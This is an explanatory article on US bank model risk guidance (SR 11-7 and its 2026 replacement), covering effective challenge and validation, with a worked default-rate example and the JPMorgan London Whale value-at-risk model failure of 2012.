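# Bank model risk management (SR 11-7), effective challenge of in-house models, and AI used inside AI companies

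## Bank models, model risk and the force of supervisory guidance

Banks run much of their business on mathematical models, many of which their own staff write. A lending model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and a pricing model values a contract that hardly anyone trades. For decades, banks have therefore had to work out how to check systems that they built, use and profit from. The people who understand a model best are usually the people who built it, and the people who use it may benefit from a flattering answer, so neither group is an obvious choice to look for its faults.

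In April 2011 US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7 (the letters stand for "Supervision and Regulation"). They expected banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. SR 11-7 was never law, but examiners assessed banks against it until the agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with a looser text, SR 26-2.

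### Models and how they go wrong

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theory and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This includes methods whose inputs are entirely expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. A large bank uses models to decide whom to lend to, value its securities, measure its risks and work out how much capital it needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.

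*Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives one reason that banks build models in-house rather than buy them from vendors. A bank may prefer assumptions drawn from its own customers to general figures about a region or a country, or may believe that it understands a market better than the public sources do. Regulation was another reason. At a workshop in 2006, the OCC noted that any bank choosing the most advanced approach to calculating its required capital for credit risk would have to develop models for the purpose. Buying a model also does not remove the risk of error, since banks that checked vendors' products properly often found material errors in them.

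Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model outputs that are wrong or misused. A model can contain a mistake in its theory, data or code, or a sound model can be misused, as when a bank fits a model to salaried homeowners and then uses it to lend to people with irregular incomes. Mark Levonian, then the OCC's chief economist, thought misuse had done much of the recent damage. When the OCC (2011) announced the new guidance, he compared bad models to car accidents, most of which are the driver's fault.

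Most models change often after they go into use, and the OCC warned in 2000 that a change can help someone evade a risk limit or disguise a loss. A modest adjustment to the assumed volatility of interest rates can sharply reduce a bank's estimated exposure, and senior managers will generally not see it. Even when no one is hiding anything, a model's users are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage, according to *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the version of the 2011 text that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted. Users may also conclude that model risk is low simply because the results look good.

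Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. VaR does not measure how much more the desk could lose on those days. The OCC complained in 2000 that decision makers often mistook such estimates for the worst case, when a bank could plausibly lose much more.

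Back-testing means comparing a model's forecasts with what later happened, over a period that the developers did not use to build it. If the desk in the example loses more than $10 million on twelve of the next 250 days, bad luck is an unlikely explanation and the model probably understates the risk. But a back-test that covers only quiet years doesn't test how well the model forecasts losses in a bad year. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter warns that estimates of loss can become too optimistic in good times, and that the available data may give a bank little information about bad times.

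### Who supervises US banks

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The OCC, part of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises insured state-chartered banks that are not members of the Federal Reserve System. In a big banking group, the Federal Reserve often supervises the parent company while the OCC supervises its bank.

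The banks differ greatly in size, so agencies tailor what they expect of them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, eight very large US groups held $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, while the 3,316 organisations in the Federal Reserve's community-bank programme held $3.1 trillion in total. The Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest groups. Examiners are government employees who inspect a bank and can require it to correct problems.

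Supervisors usually act by sending a written finding to the bank's management and board. They call it a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank must fix the problem. At the end of 2025 the eight largest groups had 121 such findings outstanding from the Federal Reserve, about fifteen each. Examiners also give each bank a rating, which they can lower if a deficiency is serious enough. The ratings and findings are confidential, so an outsider can rarely tell how often examiners have faulted a bank's models, or what happened next.

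Agencies can back the findings with enforcement orders. According to the OCC (2026), federal law allows a bank that engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice" to be punished with a cease-and-desist order, civil money penalties in more serious cases, and the withdrawal of deposit insurance by the FDIC. Congress never defined the phrase, and for most purposes the agencies decided what it covered. This largely explains why a bank would take seriously a document it had no legal duty to follow.

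### From validation to model risk management

The OCC's May 2000 bulletin already used that phrase, calling it "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice" to manage a bank's risks with unvalidated models. The OCC had seen several banks suffer serious damage because someone relied on a wrong estimate or read too much into a correct one. It reported that in many more cases, banks had escaped large losses only by luck.

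Its remedy was validation, the work of checking that a model performs as expected for its intended use. The bulletin describes three methods:

- someone independent reviews the logic of the model;
- the bank compares the model's results with those of other models;
- the bank compares its predictions with later events.

A bank was to apply these, as circumstances warranted, to a model's input data, calculations and reports. For simple models, the OCC suggested having a second person build the same model from scratch, since two people working separately are unlikely to make exactly the same error. It also wanted each bank to catalogue all its models and to have controls that prevented anyone but approved staff from changing the code.

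The bulletin's standard for independence is fairly lenient. Validators should be "as independent as possible" from the people who built the model, but a small bank that could not arrange this could have senior managers approve the model instead. The OCC also left it to senior managers to weigh the costs of validation against its benefits. Still, the bulletin was the main official text on the subject for a decade. A 2005 FDIC article describes it as the primary source of formal guidance on model governance, and an OCC speaker confirmed in 2006 that the agency was examining banks' validation processes.

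The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the 2011 guidance jointly. *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the OCC bulletin that carried the text to national banks, keeps validation at the core but extends the scope to how banks develop and use models and who governs the process. The wider scope follows from Levonian's point about drivers. A validator can certify that a model's arithmetic is right, but the bank can still get into trouble if a manager uses the model for something it was never meant to do.

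Six years later, the FDIC's *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) extended the same text, with technical changes, to the banks the FDIC supervises. The FDIC did not expect the guidance to be relevant to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

### Guidance that was not law

A bank was formally free to ignore SR 11-7, but doing so would have been unwise. Under the 2011 letter, all banking organisations "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with the guidance, and the OCC announced that it expected every national bank to consider the guidance and change its practices as necessary. The OCC also had economists and mathematicians with doctorates to help examiners apply it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a booklet in its examiners' handbook, follows the same principles.

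*Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017) reported that the FDIC had been applying the guidance to its larger and more complex banks for some time before formally adopting it. A 2016 article in the trade magazine Arizona Banker described banks that had set up or improved their model risk groups after 2011 and whose validations "still failed examinations". One trade magazine article is thin evidence, but better evidence is hard to find because examination findings are confidential.

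In April 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both Houses of Congress before it takes effect, and the Federal Reserve had never sent SR 11-7. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule.

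The Act takes its definition of a rule from the general law on administrative procedure, which broadly covers any agency statement of future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. GAO found that SR 11-7 met every part of this definition. The Federal Reserve had told GAO that its letters are not binding. GAO accepted this but held that it made no difference, because the legislative history showed that Congress had wanted to review guidance documents too.

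GAO then considered the Act's exceptions, one of which covers rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. It concluded that the guidance did not qualify, even though it was a non-binding letter to examiners and banks. The guidance could lead banks to change how they ran their internal operations, in activities at the core of their business. GAO considered this a substantial impact whether or not anyone had a legal duty to comply.

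GAO's opinion explicitly called SR 11-7 non-binding, and its conclusion concerned only the Federal Reserve's obligations to Congress. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further than GAO did when it describes SR 11-7 as a rule "carrying full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2019) explained that the main consequence for the Federal Reserve letters GAO reviewed that week was that Congress could vote to overturn them. SR 11-7 stayed in place for another six and a half years.

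In 2018 the agencies issued a joint statement that guidance creates no binding obligations. Industry petitioners asked them to turn it into a regulation, and they did so in 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) bars examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the ban expressly covers matters requiring attention (MRAs). Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. The OCC (2021) adopted a parallel rule and said it did not change the agency's longstanding policy.

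Two public-interest groups opposed the rule. A critical commenter doubted that it was possible for "human beings to parse in practice" the difference between criticism based on guidance and criticism that merely refers to it. The Federal Reserve replied that the line was clear. The critic seems to have had the stronger argument. An examiner who found a bank relying on an untested model could not write that the bank had departed from SR 11-7, but could write that the practice endangered the bank and then cite SR 11-7 for an example of a sound one. The bank would have had to fix the same problem either way, though the rule did require a specific account of the harm.

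The petitioners also asked the agencies to limit MRAs to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies refused in 2021, saying that examiners should catch weak practices before they become unsafe or break the law.

In 2026 the agencies moved much closer to the petitioners' position. In *Agencies Revise Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), which announced the replacement of the 2011 text, the FDIC said that non-compliance with the new guidance would not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Four days later, in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) instructed the Federal Reserve's examiners not to devote excessive attention to processes and documentation that pose no material risk. To issue an MRA on safety grounds, staff must now find that significant harm to the bank's finances has occurred or has a significant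 probability of occurring. They are also to rely on the bank's internal audit to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless the audit function is deficient or has not checked the fix.

The OCC and the FDIC wrote a similar standard into a binding rule, effective 2 November 2026. Opponents objected that poor policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble, but the agencies answered that this did not match their experience. The dispute matters for models because a missing validation report is, on its face, a failure of process. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), if no law has been broken, an examiner who wants to issue an MRA over a missing report must show a departure from prudent practice that has materially harmed the bank, could reasonably be expected to do so, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Otherwise,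 the examiner can offer a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides whether to act on it.

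## What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

SR 11-7, which the FDIC later adopted, sets out principles for developing, using, validating and governing models. It is 21 pages long and contains hardly any numbers. Each bank was to adapt the principles to its size and to how heavily it relied on models, so a community bank with a few simple models could do far less than a large bank.

### What counted as a model

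The agencies defined a model as having an input component, which supplies data and assumptions, a processing component, which turns them into estimates, and a reporting component, which presents the estimates in a form that managers can use. Validators were to check all three. Reports needed checking because a manager who reads "expected losses: $40 million" can easily mistake a rough estimate for a precise one. The agencies suggested that reports give a range of estimates under different assumptions, which would show managers how much the answer depended on them.

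Methods that fell outside the definition of a model received much less scrutiny. In its 2021 handbook for examiners, the OCC distinguished models from simpler quantitative tools, such as a spreadsheet that adds up figures, and accepted much lighter controls on tools. Each bank decided which of its methods were models, so a business unit that wanted to avoid validation had a reason to call its model a tool. The OCC also considered it sound practice for banks to list all their quantitative tools, which at least let someone else check the label. Methods whose output is not a number, such as a written assessment of a borrower, fell outside the definition, although the agencies still wanted banks to control them rigorously. The OCC noted that some AI might count as a model and that the controls should match the risk either way.

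The agencies traced model risk to two sources, error and misuse. Errors can enter at any stage from design to installation, including through the shortcuts developers take to make a hard calculation manageable. Misuse is sometimes deliberate, as when a bank applies an existing model to a new product because it has nothing better. A bank can also misuse a model by continuing to use it after customers start to behave differently from what its developers had in mind.

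The agencies also asked banks to consider how their models might fail together. Suppose a bank uses one forecast of house prices in its mortgage-lending model, its pricing model and its capital model. If the forecast is too high, the bank lends too much, overpays for mortgage securities and holds too little capital at the same time. Someone who validates each model separately could miss this, so the agencies wanted banks to assess model risk across the whole firm.

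Banks were to match their scrutiny of a model to its materiality, meaning how much the model mattered to their decisions and how much harm its failure would do. Complexity, uncertain inputs and wide use all increased the risk. The 2026 replacement, which the FDIC issued with the other two agencies, sets no prescriptive requirements.

### Incentives, competence and influence

When the OCC sent the guidance to national banks, it described effective challenge, the informed criticism that gets a model changed, as a central principle. The agencies thought effective challenge depended on a combination of incentives, competence and influence. A skilled analyst whose bonus depends on the model's approval has a reason to keep quiet about a fault. Someone with no stake in the model may not understand it well enough to find the fault, and a junior validator who does find it can be ignored.

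To address incentives, the agencies said that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. A separate reporting line could support this independence, but the agencies wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and should be judged by what validators do. They allowed developers and users to do some of the validation, since they often know the model best, provided that an independent person reviewed their work critically and made further checks.

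Separation only removes a reason to approve a bad model. The agencies also wanted banks to give validators a reason to look for faults, by tying their pay and performance evaluations to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews were. *Auditing Model Risk Management*, a practice guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, uses a narrower test, under which a validator qualifies if they had no part in developing the model and have no raise, bonus or promotion tied to it. A validator could meet this test and still do a lazy job, but the agencies' version is harder to apply because a bank has to measure the quality of a validation. Counting the faults a validator reports would reward trivial complaints, and the agencies did not suggest a better measure.

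A good organisational structure does not guarantee that validators are independent. The OCC's handbook warns that the people who lead development and validation tend to have very similar technical skills, and so may consult each other informally. A validator who has helped a developer solve a difficult problem later reviews work that is partly their own.

To be competent, validators needed the technical skill to analyse the model and considerable familiarity with the business that used it and its intended use. A statistician may find nothing wrong with a credit model's equations but not realise that the bank has started to accept a different kind of borrower. Validators could learn a lot from the developer, but were not to rely on the developer as their only source when judging the model's quality.

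The agencies also wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, what it assumes and what its limits are. Developers who already know this may see little point in writing it down, so the agencies asked banks to give them incentives to do so. Without documentation, a validator has to ask the developer how the model works and learns only what the developer thinks to mention.

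Influence came from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the support of senior managers. Validators were to have authority to challenge developers and users and to report their findings to more senior managers. The person they reported to had to be senior enough to get problems fixed promptly. Control staff, who measure and limit risk, were to have authority to restrict a model's use.

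A bank can write all of this into its policies without changing what it does, so the most useful evidence the agencies named is probably actual cases in which validation led the bank to change its models or how it used them. A record of such changes is hard to fake over several years. But a bank with few of them may have either good models or timid validators, and an examiner would have to read the validation reports to find out which.

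The handbook gives one procedure for settling disagreements. In a small bank, model developers and validators may report to the same manager, who could side with the developers. The OCC suggested taking such conflicts to a management committee, which would decide by a vote in which that manager typically takes no part. It also listed, among the usual duties of independent risk staff, telling senior management and the board when their opinion of a risk differs from the business unit's.

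### Why complaints from users were not enough

The agencies recognized that people who use a model every day are well placed to notice when it goes wrong. A manager who dislikes a model's output may question its assumptions and make the developers justify them, which can be healthy.

The agencies did not want a bank to depend on questions from a model's users. Users have little reason to speak up if the model does not affect their results, if a correction might hurt their line of business, or if they regard any change as expensive. They also tend to focus on the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay.

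Users' reluctance to question a flattering result can also distort a model over time. For example, traders on a desk that must keep its VaR below a limit will complain the same day if the model overstates risk and they reach the limit too early, but they have no reason to object if it understates risk and lets them take larger positions. A bank that corrects only the errors its traders report will remove the overstatements and leave the understatements. Each correction will lower the model's risk estimates further, while the bank's records will show that users have challenged the model many times. The agencies asked banks to weigh the motives behind users' comments and to seek criticism from people outside the line of business.

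### Validation before and after a model goes into use

The guidance said banks should begin validating a model before first using it, with a rigour that matched the risk. If the validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

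The guidance allowed exceptions. If a bank had too little data to validate a new model properly, it was expected to tell users and senior managers and compensate with other controls. Control staff could also grant temporary exceptions from the normal procedures, with deadlines for finishing the validation and limits on use in the meantime. These exceptions are reasonable, since a bank can't collect data on a new product until it has sold some, but a business in a hurry could also use them to deploy a model before it is fully validated.

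The agencies divided a full validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Validators evaluate conceptual soundness by examining the model's design and the evidence behind it. They compare its theory with alternatives and check whether the data resemble the customers or markets to which the bank will apply the model. They also change the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. If a 1% rise in a borrower's income moves the estimated probability of default from 2% to 5%, the model is probably unstable. Testing extreme values helps validators find the point at which the model stops working. They can do most of this work before the bank uses the model, which makes it especially important where the events of interest are rare. This part of validation is also weakened the most when validators cannot fully explain how a model works, as with some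 machine learning.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. The bank checks that the data are still complete and accurate, that only approved people can alter the code, and that every change is logged. The agencies singled out spreadsheets and similar programs that users build themselves as particularly prone to model risk. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which means comparing the model's estimates with those from another model or data source. The bank should investigate any large difference, though the benchmark may be wrong instead of the model. Close agreement is evidence for the model, but two models can agree because they share a mistake.

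The agencies also wanted banks to keep track of cases where staff overruled a model. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants whom the model would have rejected, and these borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else. The officers evidently know something that the model leaves out. The agencies considered frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, a sign that the model needed revision.

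Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing. Developers often set aside some of their original data for testing, but the agencies did not accept this as a substitute for a test on a separate period. If a bank builds and tests a model of mortgage defaults on data from 2003 to 2006, for example, it has not tested the model on a fall in house prices.

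If a model forecasts losses over five years, a back-test takes five years to produce one complete result, so the agencies also wanted banks to track early signs of trouble. For VaR, a bank was to check how many days had losses above the estimate and whether those days came in clusters. Twelve such days spread over a year may mean that the estimate is generally too low, while twelve in a single month suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn. When developers adjusted a model, the bank was to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one.

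The agencies expected banks to review every model at least once a year, though the review could simply confirm the earlier validation. They considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at some fixed interval, but did not say how long the interval should be. They also expected banks to validate material changes before putting them into use, regardless of the review schedule.

All of this applied equally to models a bank built and models it bought. Because the bank often could not see a vendor's code, it was expected to ask the vendor for test results and evidence of how the product had been developed, and then rely more on varying the inputs, comparing the product with benchmarks and tracking its own results. It also needed a plan in case the vendor went out of business. With an in-house model, only the bank itself could keep validators from seeing the code or the data.

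A bank could hire outsiders to validate its models, whether it had built or bought them. The agencies thought this might add knowledge and a further level of challenge, but it would cost money and the outsiders would need time to learn the bank's systems. Someone inside the bank still had to understand the results well enough to evaluate them and make sure the bank dealt with any problems.

### Owners, control staff, auditors and the board

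Each model was to have an owner, normally in the business unit that used it, who was accountable for its use and performance. The owner was to make sure the model had been validated and approved, tell the validators promptly about new or changed models, and give them the information they needed. Control staff were to manage the validation process and measure the risk, and they could limit a model's use. When they found a problem, they were to report it to users and senior managers with a plan for correcting it.

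The guidance asked internal audit to check whether the system worked, without repeating the validations. Auditors were to look at whether validators did their work on time and had the right incentives to find and report deficiencies, and whether model owners and control staff followed the bank's policies. An auditor who had helped validate models was not to take part in judging the system as a whole. Bankers call this arrangement the three lines of defence: the business unit takes the risk, independent risk staff challenge it, and internal audit checks both.

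The board of directors was ultimately responsible for model risk management but generally left running it to senior managers. The board or its delegates were to approve the bank's policies and review them each year. Senior managers were to report to the board regularly on significant model risk, from individual models and in total, and directors were to order changes if the risk exceeded what they would tolerate. Because few directors can assess a model's equations, the OCC wanted banks to have people who could explain models to the board in plain language. It also told examiners that minutes of board meetings could help show whether directors had discussed the risks.

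The model inventory connected these people. A business unit could keep its own list, but the agencies also wanted a specific party to maintain one for the whole firm. It was to cover models in development and models recently retired as well as those in use. For each model, the agencies suggested recording:

- its purpose, the products it was designed for, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on that use;
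- its inputs and where they come from, including other models, and its outputs and what the bank does with them;
- whether it is working properly, when someone last updated it, and any exceptions to policy;
- the people responsible for developing and validating it, the dates of past and planned validation work, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid.

The OCC's handbook adds useful fields, including whether the bank built the model itself, the status of any known problems, and any manual adjustments to the results.

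Some of these fields help the bank find problems that a single validation cannot. Comparing a model's intended purpose with its actual use can reveal misuse. The record of which models feed into others lets the bank find everyone affected by an error. But the inventory depended on owners to report their models, and an owner who wanted to avoid scrutiny could leave one off. This is presumably why the agencies asked internal auditors to check that the list was complete as well as accurate.

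### An invented example: did the default model fail?

In an invented example, a bank builds a model to forecast how many of its borrowers will default within a year. The model predicts that 2% of a portfolio of 10,000 loans, or 200 loans, will default. A year later, 260 borrowers have defaulted, and a validator has to decide whether the model has failed.

We first assume that borrowers default independently of one another. If the model is right, the expected number of defaults is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. In 95% of years, the bank should see no more than about 223 defaults. The actual number is 60 above the forecast, or 4.3 standard deviations. If the model were correct, defaults would be this high in about two of every 100,000 years, so the model fails.

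But borrowers do not default independently, since a recession puts many of them out of work at once. The one-factor model of Vasicek is a common way to allow for this. A borrower defaults if the value of their assets falls below what they owe. That value depends partly on a factor that affects everyone, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck. The asset correlation, written ρ, measures how much the shared factor matters. In a large portfolio with a predicted default rate p, the rate that the bank should exceed in only 5% of years is

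Φ( (√ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.95) + Φ⁻¹(p)) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. With p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.05, the top of the fraction is 0.224 × 1.645 − 2.054 = −1.686. Dividing by √0.95, or 0.975, gives −1.73, and about 4.2% of the normal distribution lies below that point. The bank could therefore have seen almost 420 defaults before the model failed at this level. The actual rate was 2.6%, which the bank should expect to reach or exceed in roughly one year out of four. The model passes.

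Tasche (2006) gave a similar example in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (PD stands for "probability of default"). A bank forecasts a 1% default rate for 1,000 borrowers, and 19 default. If the forecast is correct and defaults are independent, the chance of at least 19 defaults is 0.7%, so the validator can reject the forecast with 99% confidence. With a correlation of 0.05, the chance is 11.1%, and the validator can't reject the forecast at that confidence level.

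The verdict thus depends on a correlation that nobody can observe directly. Dirk Tasche, who worked at Germany's central bank, had already proposed a test that allows for correlation in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (2003). He admitted that the choice of correlation was "not so obvious" and thought that national supervisors might make it. He considered 0.05 appropriate for Germany and advised against going above 0.24, the highest value in the Basel II international capital rules.

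With a correlation of 0.2, the invented bank's threshold rises to 7%, or about 700 defaults. Even if the true default rate were 4%, twice the forecast, the model would still pass in about five years out of six. A correlation of only about 0.005 is enough for the model to pass with 260 defaults. A developer who wants the model to pass can therefore do so without cheating, by choosing a correlation that most experts would accept.

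A competent challenger would first ask what kind of forecast the model makes. Tasche calls a forecast "point-in-time" if the model uses current economic data, such as the unemployment rate. These forecasts may already capture most of what makes borrowers default together, so it can be reasonable to treat the remaining defaults as independent. That assumption is not safe for "through-the-cycle" forecasts, which are averages over good and bad years. If the invented model includes unemployment, and unemployment turned out much as the bank had assumed, the developer can't easily blame the economy for the extra 60 defaults.

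More years of data would also help. Even for a through-the-cycle forecast, it may be reasonable to treat one year's default rate as independent of the next. If the model is right and the correlation is 0.05, the chance of a default rate of 2.6% or more four years in a row is about 0.3%. But recessions can last longer than a year, which makes the calculation less reliable, and the bank would have spent those four years relying on a doubtful model to make loans.

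Suppose the validator instead splits the loans by the borrower's type of employment. The model predicted 140 defaults among the 8,000 salaried borrowers and 60 among the 2,000 self-employed borrowers, but 145 salaried and 115 self-employed borrowers defaulted. A general recession should have hurt both groups. In the one-factor model with a correlation of 0.05, when 145 salaried borrowers default in a year, there should be about 63 defaults among the self-employed. The correlation that seemed to explain the excess defaults in the whole portfolio therefore doesn't explain those among the self-employed.

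The validator cannot determine the cause from the statistics alone. Small businesses in particular may have had a bad year, in which case the model may be sound. The validator, who knows the lending business, finds another explanation in the development documents. The developers had data on very few self-employed borrowers, because the bank began lending to them in large numbers only after the model was finished. The arithmetic is correct, but the bank has been using the model on people it was not designed for.

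The lending unit has little reason to welcome this finding, since the model has let it approve more loans, and the developer can correctly say that 260 defaults pass the test at the 95% level. But the validator reports to the chief risk officer, and the control staff have the authority to restrict the model. If the validator reported to the head of lending instead, the finding might be dropped.

They record the finding in the inventory and bar the bank from using the model alone to approve or price loans to the self-employed. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter lists such a restriction among the steps open to senior managers, along with adjusting a model's output and relying on other models. Until the developers have a better version, loan officers will assess self-employed applicants individually and double the model's estimate of their default risk. The agencies warned that a cautious adjustment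 of this kind could become an excuse for not improving the model, so the entry also names the owner and sets a six-month deadline for a revised version.

The control staff see from the inventory that the bank's capital model uses the same default forecasts, so they tell that model's owner that the capital estimate is probably too low. When the revised model arrives, the validators compare both versions' forecasts with the defaults that have occurred since. Internal audit later checks how the bank approved a sample of loans to self-employed borrowers. If loan officers kept accepting the model's answer after the restriction, the validators had the competence to find the fault but lacked the influence to change what the bank did.

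## JPMorgan's value-at-risk model in 2012

In 2012 a small group of traders in London lost JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Rivals called one of them, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his trades were big enough to move the market. In late January, while the traders were still adding to their positions, the bank adopted a new in-house model that halved its estimate of the risk.

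SR 11-7 was then less than ten months old. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, whose job was to examine models before anyone used them, examined and approved this one. The case shows how effective challenge can fail at a bank with the staff and procedures for it.

A task force of the bank's managers reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with a much longer report based on emails and interviews. The two reports largely agree about the model, although neither came from a neutral party. The bank had an interest in confining the failure to one office, and the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, had helped write the law that restricts banks' speculative trading.

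### The portfolio and its risk limit

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in safe bonds. It also ran a "synthetic credit portfolio" of credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a company defaults on its debt. Most of the CIO's swaps covered whole indices of companies. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge that would make money in a credit crisis, when the bank would be losing money on its loans.

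In late 2011 senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure from which regulators calculate how much capital a bank needs. Closing out positions would have been expensive, so the traders instead sold a great deal of new insurance to offset the insurance they had bought. The old and new swaps covered different indices and periods, so their prices did not move together as the traders had hoped. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* (2012) traces part of the loss to this decision to add a second hedge. According to the Senate report, the portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of debt insured, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

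The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, where VaR is the daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the CIO's VaR went over this limit and pushed the bank's total VaR over the bankwide limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved raising the bankwide limit to $140 million until 31 January. His staff had told him that an improved model for the portfolio was coming soon. According to an estimate in an internal email, the new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

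### How the model was approved

The CIO had respectable reasons for wanting a new model. The old one was crude, and new international capital rules known as Basel 2.5 called for something better. But the CIO was also about to break a limit, and it complained that the old model was too conservative, meaning that it overstated the portfolio's risk. The 2011 guidance told banks not to mistake this kind of complaint for independent challenge.

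Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the CIO's London office, built the new model. According to the task force, he had never developed a VaR model before and did not get the help he asked for. He reported to a trader. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes an email of 23 January in which that trader told him to "keep the pressure" on the staff reviewing the model.

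The Model Review Group concentrated on the model's methodology and on test results supplied by the CIO. The reviewers did not compare the new model's estimates with those of the old one. They reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and therefore more accurate, so a comparison would add nothing. This assumed what the validation was supposed to test. The old estimate may well have been too high, but the new one was only half as large, and the difference needed to be explained, position by position if necessary.

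The reviewers also accepted very little back-testing. The bank's policy left the amount to their discretion, and the CIO said it lacked the data for a longer test because each day's estimate needed the portfolio's positions for the previous 264 trading days. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that lacked such data was supposed to compensate with other controls. JPMorgan could have run the old model alongside the new one for six months and applied the limit to the higher of the two figures. This would have cost very little, but it would have left the CIO over its limit.

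The reviewers noticed that the calculation ran on spreadsheets and judged the manual process "error prone", according to Calleam, a consultancy that reproduces the task force's conclusions. They approved the model anyway, on the basis of a plan for the CIO to automate the calculation. The task force found that the reviewers had no grounds for believing the CIO could do so on the proposed timetable, and that neither they nor the CIO's risk managers checked whether it had.

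On 30 January the group authorised the CIO to use the model, starting with the figures for 27 January, the previous trading day. The new model halved the CIO's VaR for 27 January, from $132 million to $66 million. This put the CIO well within its limit again, a day before the temporary increase in the bankwide limit was due to expire. Formal approval of the model followed on 1 February.

### The spreadsheets

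Running the model required copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another every day. Hagan operated it himself, and the task force found that the formulas and code changed often, with little control. The spreadsheets, a kind the guidance had warned about, contained a serious mistake.

VaR depends on how much prices usually move from day to day. The model was supposed to measure each movement as a percentage by dividing the difference between the new and old rates by their average. The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the task force's finding that the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead, an error that probably muted volatility "by a factor of two".

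Suppose the annual premium for insuring $10,000 of debt rises from $100 to $110. The correct movement is the difference divided by the average, which is 10/105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by the sum instead, so it would record 10/210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the mistake halves every movement. It therefore also halves the standard deviation of the movements, which is the usual measure of volatility.

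Suppose that daily movements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3%, and that the portfolio gains or loses $20 million for each 1% movement. The standard deviation of its daily profit is then 3 × $20 million = $60 million. A normally distributed loss exceeds 1.645 standard deviations on 5% of days, so the correct VaR is 1.645 × $60 million, or about $99 million, which is over the CIO's limit of $95 million. The faulty formula gives a VaR of $49 million, so the traders could almost double their positions before reaching the limit.

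The formula error may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, even though that drop is also exactly half. The task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, whether it affected every instrument or how much it lowered the VaR in total, and it thought that changes in the correlations had partly offset the error. The new methodology might have produced a lower figure even without any mistakes.

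The data was also flawed. Some of the portfolio's instruments traded so rarely that the CIO recorded the same price for several days in a row, which made their prices appear perfectly stable in the model. The task force found that the CIO had tried to estimate these prices from those of similar, more actively traded instruments, but had not done so consistently.

Even a short back-test can have a good chance of catching an error of this size. If a model reports half the true VaR and daily profits are normally distributed, losses will exceed the estimate on about 20% of days instead of the intended 5%. Over two months, or 42 trading days, the bank should expect about nine such losses instead of two. If it investigated whenever it saw six or more, it would catch the fault nearly nine times out of ten, and would raise a false alarm about one time in fifty when the model was correct.

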